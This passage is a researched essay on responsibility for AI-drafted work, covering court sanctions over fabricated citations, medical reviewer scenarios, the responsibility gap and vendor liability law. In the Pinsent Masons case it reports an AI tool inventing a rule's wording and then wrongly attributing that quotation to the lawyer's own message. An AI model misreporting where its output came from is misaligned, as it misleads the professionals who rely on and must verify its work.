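The junior associate in Kansas could hardly have refused to sign. His superiors had told him to make limited edits to the work of a lawyer with 30 years' experience and did not expect him to check the law. Robinson wrote that they had put him in an "untenable position". People who would risk their jobs by refusing are not free in the ordinary sense, so it seems wrong to blame them as if they were.

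One argument for holding the signer responsible is that most signers have more options than approving or resigning. In Kansas, the lead attorney and the senior counsel signed briefs they had not read, but as Robinson put it, "they did not have to sign the documents". The lawyer who used ChatGPT was caring for his dying mother and aunt at the time. Robinson was sympathetic, but pointed out that the lawyer could have asked one of his co-counsel for help or the court for more time.

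Holding the signer responsible works well for senior people but poorly for junior ones. Robinson found that the associate had also broken the rule by not making a reasonable inquiry, but imposed no further penalty on him. Calling him accountable but not responsible would arguably have been clearer. He had to explain his signature to the court, but most of the fault lay with the superiors who had arranged the work so that nobody checked it. A doctor whose employer threatens to fire slow reviewers, as Debby Day said Cigna did, is in a similar position.

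Another objection is that professionals may soon have little choice about using AI. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, concluded that a professional can be negligent for not using AI where a reasonable professional of the same rank and specialism would have. The taskforce's example, reported in Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, is a solicitor who fails to advise a client to consider AI for reviewing a large set of documents.

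Signers who are required to use AI are still free to check its output. A solicitor, for example, can use a model to sort 50,000 documents and still read the 30 that matter most. But this freedom shrinks if clients or employers expect AI to save so much time that none remains for checking. Signers may then be formally free to reject outputs but unable to find out which ones to reject.

### Who relies on a signature

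People who receive a signed document often check it themselves. In *Leiske* and in the Kansas case, the opposing lawyers found the false citations. These courts may have relied on the other side's suspicion at least as much as on the signature.

However, opponents are not always present. In the English case of *Cork v Smith*, the law firm Pinsent Masons made a block transfer application, which asks a court to move all of an insolvency practitioner's cases to someone else. Judges normally decide these applications on paper, without a hearing or opposing argument. *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (Mullen, 2026) describes them as part of a judge's daily paperwork, with no time set aside for them.

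On 20 March 2026 Judge Mullen asked what power the court had to release a liquidator from liability as part of such a transfer. Pinsent Masons replied with a letter quoting Insolvency Rule 12.37(5), which appeared to provide that power, but the quoted text does not exist. Mullen knew the rule, was surprised by the quotation and looked it up. A judge who knew the rule less well might have accepted the letter.

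Mullen then traced how the quotation had got through. A recently qualified solicitor, identified only as Lawyer A, had looked up the rule using an AI tool that the firm was piloting. The tool produced the invented text, followed by a warning to verify the wording on the government's legislation website. Lawyer A did not verify it, and sent the text to a senior associate without mentioning AI.

The senior associate had once looked for such a power without finding one, but assumed that Lawyer A had found something she had missed. The supervising partner took the quotation at face value and replied that the letter looked "good to go". Because the partner had already approved it, the senior associate gave the letter only a cursory review and called it "fine". Seventeen minutes later, Lawyer A asked the tool for the exact wording again and received another warning to check it. When Lawyer A asked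 where the quotation had come from, the tool wrongly attributed it to Lawyer A's own message.

Any of the three lawyers could have found the error in about a minute by opening the rule. Because they relied on each other, the firm's approval was worth much less than it appeared. The case also suggests why a named signer helps. The letter gave a contact but did not identify its author, so Mullen had to order whoever had written it, and the partner in charge, to provide witness statements.

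When the court pointed out that the text did not exist, Pinsent Masons sent a second letter, which Lawyer A had also prepared with AI. It described the invented words as a "summary conclusion" that the firm had not intended as a direct quotation. Mullen was "astonished" because the first letter had set the words apart in italics after the phrase "provides as follows". The partner seems not to have known about the second letter, and the senior associate accepted that she should have shown it to him.

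Clarkslegal's *Litigation and Artificial Intelligence* reports that the court publicly admonished the firm, the partner and the senior associate. The firm had already referred itself to the solicitors' regulator and agreed to pay its former clients' costs. SCC Online's *Verify Before You File* (2026) notes that a clear explanation and an apology might have ended the matter, leaving the firm to bear only the costs. People who rely on a signature therefore need the signer to provide both an accurate document and a truthful account when they question it.

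### What courts count in a signer's favour

This helps to explain why courts often find the same breach but impose very different penalties. In August 2026, Judge Choe-Groves dealt with a lawyer in *Disruptive Resources, LLC v. Ballistic Barrier Products Inc* who had used AI to draft part of a patent brief. He jumped from section to section while editing it and missed a page that argued for the wrong interpretation of the patent's terms. He discovered the errors himself and told the other side, and both sides then told the court.

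Judge Choe-Groves did not sanction him, although his opponents had wasted time answering arguments he later withdrew. The judge contrasted his openness with the conduct of counsel in *Mata*, who kept defending the fake cases after the court questioned whether they existed.

Blaming a subordinate does not seem to help the signer. In January 2026 the US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026) considered a senior New York lawyer's motion that cited invented cases. The lawyer had responded by firing the new lawyer who used AI. The judge observed that the senior lawyer had not explained why she had failed to read the cases herself, or why she had not treated the mistake as a lesson. The penalty was $4,000, according to Mealey's *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites* (2026).

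Inventing an excuse is even worse. Brinsa describes a federal prosecutor who filed fabricated quotations and then told the court that he had filed a draft by mistake, without disclosing that he had used AI. The Justice Department's ethics office found that he had knowingly violated his duty to be honest with the court.

Courts are less consistent about people who sign at the last minute. American courts often require out-of-state lawyers to work with local counsel, a lawyer admitted to that court who must also sign filings. In November 2026 a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules with a brief containing false authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the third lawyer, the local counsel, had received the filing at the last minute but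 still took responsibility for its errors.

The local counsel in Kansas also received the briefs on the day they were due and accepted responsibility. He volunteered not to sponsor out-of-state lawyers for a year but still had to pay $1,000. The two cases look alike on the main points, though the Delaware judge may have had facts that distinguish them.

The Kansas result fits the argument for signer responsibility better than the Delaware result does. Robinson explained that a local signature gives a filing "a presumption of legitimacy", which is why the court requires one. If receiving a document late were a full excuse, lawyers could avoid responsibility by sending documents late. The Delaware result is easier to defend as a judgement about punishment, since the magistrate judge found that local counsel had broken the rules.

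Leniency towards people who confess seems justified, even though it lets some careless signers escape with an apology. Whoever discovers an error is usually the first person able to correct it, and a heavy penalty for admitting it would give them a reason to stay silent.

### Whether sparing the firm rewards paperwork

Delaware's version of Rule 11 makes a law firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations unless there are "exceptional circumstances". In the November letter, Will found such circumstances at Richards Layton. According to Brinsa, a policy the firm adopted in July 2025 required an experienced lawyer to check any AI output for errors and omissions. Over 200 staff had also taken a course in AI ethics by the time Rollo filed the brief.

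There are good reasons for this result. The policy was about six months old when Rollo filed the brief, so the firm had not written it to influence the judge. It required the check that he failed to make. Firms would also have less reason to take precautions if they had to pay either way.

But a policy and a training course are not very exceptional. Sullivan & Cromwell had both when it filed its error-filled bankruptcy motion. If measures this common are enough to excuse a firm, joint responsibility will rarely apply to large firms with compliance departments and will fall mainly on small ones. Rollo's failure is also harder to separate from his firm's, because the firm had chosen him to lead its AI subcommittee and its pilot of the tool.

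Some of the facts were also disputed. Law360's *Richards Layton Under Fire Amid Bid To Avoid AI Sanctions* reports that over the summer, another firm asked for permission to submit more information about what it called inconsistencies in Richards Layton's attempt to avoid sanctions.

Other judges have been harder on firms. In Kansas, the lead attorney and the senior counsel argued that their firm banned AI and that they had no reason to suspect an outside colleague of using it. Robinson answered that a ban without training, enforcement or verification gives little assurance, especially when the firm works with outsiders the ban does not cover. The English court admonished Pinsent Masons as well as two of its lawyers, although the firm had an AI policy and, according to New Law Journal, had recently invested in AI training. The firm's misleading second letter partly explains the harsher treatment.

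The best evidence of good practice would be proof that lawyers routinely followed the policy. In July, Will asked Richards Layton for its written policies and for details of how it had communicated them, its training and its technical safeguards, but did not specifically ask how often its lawyers complied. A firm could answer that question by showing, for twenty recent briefs, who had opened each cited case before filing. Those records would help show whether one lawyer's lapse was an exception or the policy was mostly paperwork. Sparing Richards Layton was a reasonable decision about who was most at fault, but it gives other firms a stronger reason to write policies than to check whether anyone follows them.

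### The same rule in other professions

Professional bodies for lawyers, several of which Robinson quotes, had reached similar conclusions before most of these rulings. California's state bar advised in 2023 that professional judgement "cannot be delegated to generative AI". Under a Texas ethics opinion of February 2025, lawyers should always verify AI responses and should not charge clients for the time that AI saves. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from 2024, also requires managers to set clear policies on AI and make sure their staff are trained.

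Linux kernel programmers, who maintain the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers, add a "Signed-off-by" line with their name to every change they submit. The project's guidance on AI coding assistants allows only a person to add this line, and that person must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. A separate "Assisted-by" line records which AI tool the programmer used.

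The Linux sign-off line certifies less than a lawyer's signature does. A contributor who adds it confirms that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence, but does not promise that the code works. The duty to review AI-written code comes from the separate guidance. Because people can sign for very different things, the first premise has to be established for each kind of signature.

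Scientific publishing has a stricter rule. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, does not allow chatbots to be authors because they cannot be responsible for the accuracy of the work. Human authors are responsible for everything they submit, including anything AI wrote. Since 2023, the preprint server arXiv has similarly required each author to take full responsibility for the whole paper, however its contents were produced.

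Under Rule 11, a lawyer who made a reasonable inquiry has done enough, even if an error remains. The arXiv policy holds authors responsible even after a reasonable inquiry. This standard is realistic for a paper with two authors, but some physics papers have thousands of authors, none of whom could check every page. For most of them, "responsibility" can only mean accountability, such as helping to explain and correct an error.

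Medical regulators also hold the person who uses the tool responsible. Guidance from Australia's national regulator makes practitioners responsible for checking the accuracy of an AI scribe's notes. The US Federation of State Medical Boards advised in 2024 that physicians are responsible for how they use AI and should be ready to explain why they followed or rejected its recommendations.

The argument for signer responsibility applies to clinical letters much as it does in law, because a doctor can look up a dose as easily as a lawyer can look up a quotation. With a diagnosis, however, a doctor may examine the patient, read the whole record, agree with a recommendation that most competent colleagues would also have accepted, and still be wrong. That doctor has made a reasonable check, so the argument gives no grounds for blame. It applies most clearly to errors that the signer could have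 found by checking a source.

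## The case against placing all the blame on the reviewer

Philosophers usually require both control and knowledge before holding someone at fault. Matthias writes in *The responsibility gap* that the person must know the particular facts surrounding the action, and must be able to decide freely and choose among suitable alternatives.

A reviewer has no control over what the model writes, but usually has some control over whether it takes effect. How much depends on whether the reviewer can check the output and refuse it. Not knowing about an error excuses a reviewer only if nobody could reasonably have expected them to find it. If ignorance were always an excuse, reviewers could escape blame by never looking.

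### Three reviewers

Suppose three doctors each approve an AI-drafted discharge letter that later harms a patient.

Dr Avery has ten minutes for each letter and the prescription record open on a second screen, but approves a letter without checking it against the record. The letter lists ten times the right dose. Avery could have checked, and one glance at the record would have revealed the error, so Avery is at fault. The lawyer fined in *Leiske v. Kidd* was in much the same position. But Avery's fault doesn't excuse anyone else. If the hospital knew that the AI tool often got doses wrong and kept using it anyway, the hospital is at fault too.

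Dr Blake has to approve 300 letters an hour, which leaves 12 seconds for each, and misses the same error. Blake could not have checked every dose, so most of the fault lies with whoever set the pace. Blake still knew that the letters were unchecked and that family doctors would assume they had been checked. How much this counts against Blake depends on what Blake risked by refusing. A senior consultant who could safely have complained has a weaker excuse than a doctor who risked being fired for working slowly.

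Dr Costa checks every dose and diagnosis against the record, then approves a letter stating that the patient has no known allergies. The allergy list in the record is empty. The only mention of a severe reaction to penicillin is on page 60 of a scanned file from another hospital. Costa had control over the letter but did not know about the reaction, and ordinary care would not have revealed it. Costa is therefore not at fault, though the patient can still expect an explanation.

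After the patient collapses, somebody will search the file for "penicillin" and find it on page 60 within a minute, which will make the check look easy. A fair assessment would compare what the reviewer read with what a careful colleague would have read without knowing which word to search for.

An employer can also predict that careful reviewers will miss some errors. If 20 get through at a hospital in a year, carelessness may explain some of them, so each is worth investigating. But if the hospital treats every miss as a personal failing, it may replace its reviewers and still have about 20 errors get through the next year.

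### The moral crumple zone

Blame can fall on someone like Blake even when other people had more control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) calls such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation at the operator's expense.

One of Elish's two main cases is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. At 4 am on 28 March, two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water that carries heat away from the reactor's primary cooling system. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed. A relief valve then opened to release pressure but jammed, letting cooling water drain out. Backup pipes should have supplied more, but somebody had left their valves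 closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed this.

The operators also had no direct reading of the water level and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. They thought there was too much water, so they switched off the remaining emergency pumps. More than a third of the reactor's core melted, although no deaths were directly attributed to the accident.

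Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". A presidential commission later wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures", though it also found systemic problems and recommended better control room design. The operators made the accident worse, but designers had built the control room without a gauge the operators needed, and managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running.

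A reviewer who receives a fluent draft without the underlying record is in a similar position to operators watching the wrong tank. In the London diabetes case, an NHS spokesman blamed human error for a record in which the software had invented a hospital. This only partly fits the pattern Elish describes, because the reviewer had the original document and had already spotted the mistake, so the human error was real.

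Elish chose the accidents to illustrate the idea and studied mainly press coverage and official reports, so the paper does not establish how common moral crumple zones are. It also includes a counterexample, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error. Patients sued the manufacturer, and the New York Times blamed a "Computer Mistake" in a headline. Elish notes that the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault, and that the technicians had no way of seeing it. An operator is probably most at risk of unfair blame when an error makes the news before anyone has investigated it.

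### The responsibility gap

Elish is concerned with blame that falls on the wrong person. In 2004 Matthias raised the possibility that there may be no right person, and called this a responsibility gap. The argument has five premises:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it.
2. With neural networks and similar methods, programmers no longer write out the machine's behaviour, and they cannot inspect what it has learned for errors.
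3. Useful machines will have to go on learning while in use, so their surroundings will shape them and they will make mistakes along the way.
4. In a growing number of situations, no human expert can supervise the machine, because it has more information than the expert, works too fast, or would cost too much to supervise.
5. Society will not give up these machines, because simpler ones cannot do the work.

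It follows that for a growing class of errors, nobody has enough control to be fairly held responsible.

The second premise describes language models well. The third fits them less well, since a drafting tool need not learn from the letters it writes, though nobody can predict its exact wording. The fourth premise matters most for human review. Matthias considers having an expert verify every machine diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but dismisses this in a footnote because the machine is meant for places without experts, and if every machine could have an expert, "nobody would need the machine in the first place".

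AI drafting has turned out differently. Hospitals with plenty of doctors use it because reading a letter usually takes less time than writing one. A draft also waits for approval, whereas the self-learning lift in one of Matthias's examples acts without it and strands an executive on the 34th floor. The reviewer can read what the model wrote and doesn't have to predict it. If a reasonable check would reveal the error and the reviewer has time to make it, somebody has enough control and there is no responsibility gap. A gap can remain for errors like Costa's, and the reviewer also has less control when an employer makes it impractical to check properly, as in Blake's case.

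### Replies to the gap

One reply is that even if nobody could foresee a particular error, somebody chose to use the system. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a military commander who knowingly deploys an unpredictable system that then unlawfully kills civilians. If the commander had enough knowledge and training, they can fairly be blamed for that decision.

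The philosopher Robert Sparrow objected in 2007 that this would sometimes make officers "entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control" (quoted in Danaher, 2017, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*). The objection is weaker if people are blamed for taking the risk rather than for the particular error. A hospital director cannot control which letter will contain an invented dose, but can control whether doctors have 12 seconds or five minutes to look for it. If the director had good evidence that the tool was safe and gave reviewers enough time, then on this view nobody is to blame.

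Another reply is that people can accept responsibility in advance. Champagne and Tonkens (2013) call this "blank check" responsibility in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*. A person of high standing would agree to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon does, even if they did not cause it, in exchange for the prestige of the office.

Signing off on AI output can look like agreeing to answer for its errors. That agreement may make the signer accountable, and perhaps liable, but it does not make them careless or put them at fault. The arrangement should also be fair. A medical director has the pay and authority that go with answering for other people's mistakes, while a junior doctor told to approve drafts has much less of both and may be unable to refuse. Accountability by agreement is therefore a better argument for naming a senior person than for blaming whoever clicked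 "approve".

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also argue that Matthias treats several problems as one. They distinguish four gaps, and the table shows how each applies to reviewing AI output.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who can fairly be blamed for a harm | Costa misses the allergy, and the hospital and vendor had also taken reasonable care |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons to others | A doctor cannot tell a patient why the software suggested a diagnosis |
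| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a decision to the public | A benefits office cannot explain a refusal because a contractor keeps its method secret |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise a duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to fulfil it | A product manager thinks only about making approval faster |

Blaming the reviewer does little about the other gaps, though it may appear to close the first. It won't help the doctor explain the diagnosis or give the product manager a reason to slow down. Some of these gaps are also not new, since large organisations have long caused harms to which many people contributed a little and for which no single person is clearly to blame.

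Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that some culpability gaps are unavoidable and morally acceptable, and Costa's case may be one of them. The patient should still receive an explanation and perhaps compensation, but neither requires the hospital to find somebody at fault.

### How people assign blame

Jurors and managers may not apply these distinctions. In a randomised experiment that Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, more than 1,300 participants judged radiologists accused of missing an abnormality. They blamed a radiologist more if the AI had found the abnormality. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein thinks such a miss could be worse for a radiologist than one made without any AI.

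In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, participants were less likely to find a radiologist liable for missing an abnormality if the AI had missed it too. Telling them the AI's error rates also reduced the blame. This makes sense because a radiologist who overrules a system with many false alarms looks less careless than one who overrules a system that is almost always right.

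The team's follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (*Nature Health*, March 2026), tested whether the radiologist's way of working matters. It describes a 50-year-old who arrives at an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flags the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist sees no bleeding. The patient then receives a blood-thinning drug and suffers permanent brain damage.

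Researchers randomly assigned 282 mock jurors to one of two versions of a case in which a radiologist made the same mistake. When the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% of jurors found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care. When the radiologist read it first without the AI and again with it, 52.9% did. Jurors therefore seem to have given credit for the more careful process.

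AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that a single reading may look like passive deference to the AI. But the radiologist in this case overruled the AI, which is hard to reconcile with deference. Jurors may have thought that reading a scan twice is more careful than reading it once, or that an opinion formed before seeing the AI's is more independent. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the radiologist who formed an opinion before seeing the AI's also read the scan twice. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody yet knows whether a double reading would reduce blame when the AI misses the abnormality too. Even with two readings, more than half the jurors sided against the radiologist.

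An experiment on legal decisions gives some reason to doubt that people always blame the nearest human. Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, gave each of 300 adults one of three descriptions of a case in which relevant mitigating information had received too little weight. Participants rated how responsible a human reviewer and the AI were, each on a scale from 1 to 7.

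| Role of the AI | Human reviewer's responsibility | AI's responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Searched and organised documents | 5.56 | 1.99 |
| Made a recommendation that the reviewer could revise or reject | 4.44 | 3.22 |
| Did most of the analysis, while the reviewer mainly looked for obvious procedural errors | 3.87 | 4.76 |

Participants blamed the reviewer less when the reviewer had less control, which is the opposite of what a moral crumple zone would produce. But they had read descriptions of exactly how little the reviewer did, and newspaper readers rarely know that. Participants were also all aged 18 to 35 and rated only the reviewer and the AI, so the results don't show how much they would have blamed the organisation that set up the process.

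It is often unclear within organisations who should answer for AI. Pearl Meyer, a firm that advises on executive pay and leadership, surveyed 108 executives and board members in February and March 2026. *Boards say the C-suite owns AI strategy. The C-suite doesn’t agree* (Gerut, 2026) reports that 32% of the executives said top management as a group was accountable for AI strategy. Another 27% named individual business leaders, 22% the level below top management and 17% the heads of functions such as finance and legal. In a later Pearl Meyer survey, described in *Companies are spending trillions on AI* (Gerut, 2026), only 34% of top executives said it was consistently clear who makes decisions about AI, compared with 53% of board members.

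ISACA (2026), a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, found similar disagreement when it polled people on who is ultimately responsible for AI. Of the respondents, 28% chose the board or executives, 18% chose the chief information or technology officer, 13% chose the chief information security officer, and 20% did not know.

These surveys concern leadership and general responsibility, so they do not show whom executives or ordinary employees would blame for a particular error that a colleague had approved. Still, when no senior person is clearly responsible for a tool, the reviewer whose name is on the output may be the easiest person to blame. Many radiologists seem to expect this. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% foresaw the radiologist taking legal responsibility for a bad outcome from an AI system, and 41%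 favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

### Blame for following the AI and for overruling it

Reviewers appear to risk blame whether they follow AI output or overrule it. Courts have punished lawyers for following AI output that was wrong, while mock jurors punish radiologists for overruling AI output that was right. Experiments on cancer treatment help to answer the separate question of whether the same reviewer would be blamed for both.

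*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) gave 2,000 American adults one of four versions of a story. An AI system recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose, and the doctor either follows the advice or gives the other dose. The treatment harms the patient in every version, and participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was from 1 to 7. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with American and German adults and with German physicians, whose profession supplies the experts German courts rely on. The table gives the average ratings.

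| AI's advice and doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The article prints the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an evident slip on a seven-point scale.)

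Comparing doctors who gave the same dose most clearly isolates the effect of the AI. In 2020, American adults rated a doctor 1.22 points higher if the AI had recommended the dose given, whether that dose was standard or unusual. By 2023, overruling the AI still counted against the doctor, but the difference had shrunk to 0.42 for both doses. The two studies recruited people through different survey companies, so attitudes may have changed less than the ratings did.

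This evidence supports only half of the bind, because overruling the AI tends to attract more blame but following it tends to offer some protection. When the AI recommends the unusual dose, the doctor has no clearly safer choice, since the recent reasonableness ratings for accepting and rejecting it were statistically equivalent. But both ratings were around 5 out of 7 among American and German adults, and higher among physicians, so neither choice looked especially unreasonable.

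Lawyers have been punished for following AI mainly when they could easily have checked the sources. The doctor in the cancer story had no document that would settle the right dose. A reviewer is therefore more likely to be blamed for following AI when its output is easy to check, and for overruling it when the decision rests on judgement. Many jobs involve both, so a doctor could be blamed twice over the same letter, for accepting an invented dose and for rejecting a correct diagnosis.

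The imbalance could still distort decisions. Grayson Baird, one of the radiology researchers, told Penn State, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." A doctor who correctly overrules the AI usually gets little credit, because nobody else notices the harm that was prevented.

Suppose following the AI's advice would harm 10% of patients and overruling it would harm 8%. If jurors blamed the doctor for half of the harms that came from following the advice and three quarters of those that came from overruling it, the doctor's chance of being blamed would be 5% for following and 6% for overruling. A doctor who wanted to avoid blame would follow the AI, although overruling it would be better for patients.

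## The responsibility of developers, vendors and employers

A doctor who fears blame can follow the AI or overrule it, but usually cannot change the model, buy a different tool or ask for fewer letters to sign. Employers, vendors and developers make those decisions, so they may share responsibility when a reviewer misses an error.

The argument for holding employers responsible starts with their control over how the work is done. The hospital that gave Dr Blake 12 seconds per letter chose both the tool and the pace. It also sees all its reviewers' errors, so it can notice a pattern that no single doctor would. And it keeps the money it saves when doctors sign drafts instead of writing letters, so it seems fair for it to bear some of the resulting losses.

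An employer's control has limits, though. The hospital in Groningen could not choose the tool's model or write its prompt. It can be held responsible for buying the tool and for how its staff use it, but much less so for a fabricated sentence in the tool's output.

A hospital cannot retrain the model it uses. Suppose a model turns a weekly dose into a daily one in 1 of every 5,000 letters that mention a weekly drug, and hospitals use it for a million such letters a year. That makes 200 errors a year. Reviewers who catch 80% of them leave 40, and they have to repeat the work every year, while one correction by the developer might remove nearly all 200. The vendor could also reduce the errors by rewriting the prompt or adding a check that compares every dose with the prescription record.

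Another argument for making vendors liable is that they can spread the cost of injuries across their customers. If errors that reviewers miss cause 20 injuries a year, at €50,000 each, a vendor whose tool drafts a million letters a year could cover the €1 million total by charging one euro more per letter. A patient who bore the cost of one injury alone might lose their home. This argument applies even when everybody took care, as in Dr Costa's case, so a responsibility gap need not leave the patient without compensation. But it supports only liability and does not show that the vendor is to blame.

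### Objections to company responsibility

When somebody uses a general-purpose model in an unexpected way, its developer can fairly argue that no company could foresee or test every use. The same model may write wedding speeches and hospital discharge letters. This defence offers little protection to a vendor that sells a discharge-letter tool to hospitals, or to a developer that supplies a model to that vendor knowing what it is for.

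Companies also warn users to check the output. In the Pinsent Masons case, the tool gave two such warnings, so it is hard to blame its maker for much of what followed. But a warning attached to every answer doesn't show which answers are wrong, and such general warnings had weak and mixed effects in the studies Blanchard and colleagues reviewed.

The objection that liability deters useful products is harder to answer. Suppose a tool prevents 30 injuries that doctors' own letters would have caused, but causes 10 new ones. Patients are better off overall, but the vendor may have to compensate all 10, and nobody directly rewards it for preventing the 30. It could charge hospitals more for safer letters if hospitals notice the drop in injuries. If they don't, the vendor may withdraw the tool. This seems a better reason to judge the tool against the letters doctors would otherwise write than to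 exempt the vendor from liability altogether, because an exempt vendor has less reason to fix the errors that cause the 10 injuries.

### The airline and its chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It answered that someone who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price flights and applied in time. The airline refused the refund, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

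In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and he saw no reason why customers should check one part of the airline's website against another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

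The ruling is relevant to human review even though no employee had reviewed the chatbot's answer. A lawyer or doctor who is paid to check output cannot simply trust it. The client or patient who receives the signed result is more like Moffatt, who was entitled to rely on the company's answer without checking it. Adding a reviewer does not free an employer from liability, because in most legal systems employers must pay for harm that their employees negligently cause at work.

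*Moffatt* carries little weight as a precedent. In a message to other legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) described the case as a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Air Canada also lost one defence because it failed to produce the contract it relied on, and a company that produced its contract might do better.

American courts have since let some claims against vendors go ahead. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California allowed a rejected job applicant to argue that Workday, whose software screens applications, had acted as the employers' agent. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to sue the maker of a companion chatbot over her son's death, and treated the app as a product for her claims about its design. Both judges decided only that the cases could continue.

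### California's ban on blaming the AI

Since 1 January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* (AB 316) has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm, an argument much like Air Canada's. The rule therefore covers developers, vendors and deployers.

The law firm Baker Botts calls AB 316's prohibition "narrow but targeted". It creates no new right to sue, so an injured person must still prove negligence or some other ground. Defendants keep their other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. A vendor that cannot tell a California jury that the model acted on its own can therefore still argue that the doctor should have read the letter. AB 316 could increase the pressure on reviewers, because a company that can no longer blame the software has more reason to blame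 the person who approved the output.

Two federal bills from 2025 would move American law in opposite directions. The RISE Act, introduced by Senator Cynthia Lummis, would protect AI developers from civil claims when a doctor, lawyer or similar professional used their tool, provided they had published documentation of the tool's design and known weaknesses. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over defective design or inadequate warnings. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

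### Software as a product in the EU

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) goes much further than AB 316. It replaces a 1985 directive and makes manufacturers liable for defective products whether or not they were careless. Software now counts as a product, including AI that customers use over the internet. The rules cover products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) set that date, which is a day earlier than in the original text.

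Older products remain under the old rules, but an update can count as a new product if it substantially changes what the software does or the risks it poses. If a vendor puts a very different model into a letter-drafting tool from 2025, the new directive might apply to that tool.

"Manufacturer" includes the vendor that builds a tool, a company that puts its own brand on another company's tool, and an organisation that develops a product for its own use. A European hospital that built its own drafting tool, as Stanford did, could be both deployer and manufacturer. The developer of a model inside a vendor's tool can also be liable, as the maker of a defective component. If the vendor and the developer are both liable, the injured person can claim full compensation from either.

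A claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its foreseeable use, including mistakes caused by poor concentration. A warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe. A vendor would therefore struggle to defend a tool that is safe only if the doctor using it never gets tired.

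It's less clear how safe the public is entitled to expect a drafting tool to be. If the tool's letters contain fewer dangerous errors than letters doctors write themselves, the vendor can argue that one wrong dose does not make it defective. A patient can answer that nobody expects software to change a dose that was correct in the record. Courts will have to decide whether to judge the tool by the single letter or by its overall error rate, and the directive contains no formula for that.

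Manufacturers can also avoid liability if the most advanced scientific knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. AI companies will probably find this defence hard to use for ordinary hallucinations, which are well known in the field. Finland plans not to offer it.

### Disclosure and presumptions

Patients rarely know how a drafting tool works, and Epic's prompt at Groningen is confidential. Under the directive, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must keep the order proportionate and can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who sees them. It can also require the defendant to present technical material in an understandable form.

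Sometimes the court must presume part of the claim, unless the defendant proves otherwise:

| What has happened | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant does not disclose evidence it has to disclose | The product was defective |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage | The product was defective |
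| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
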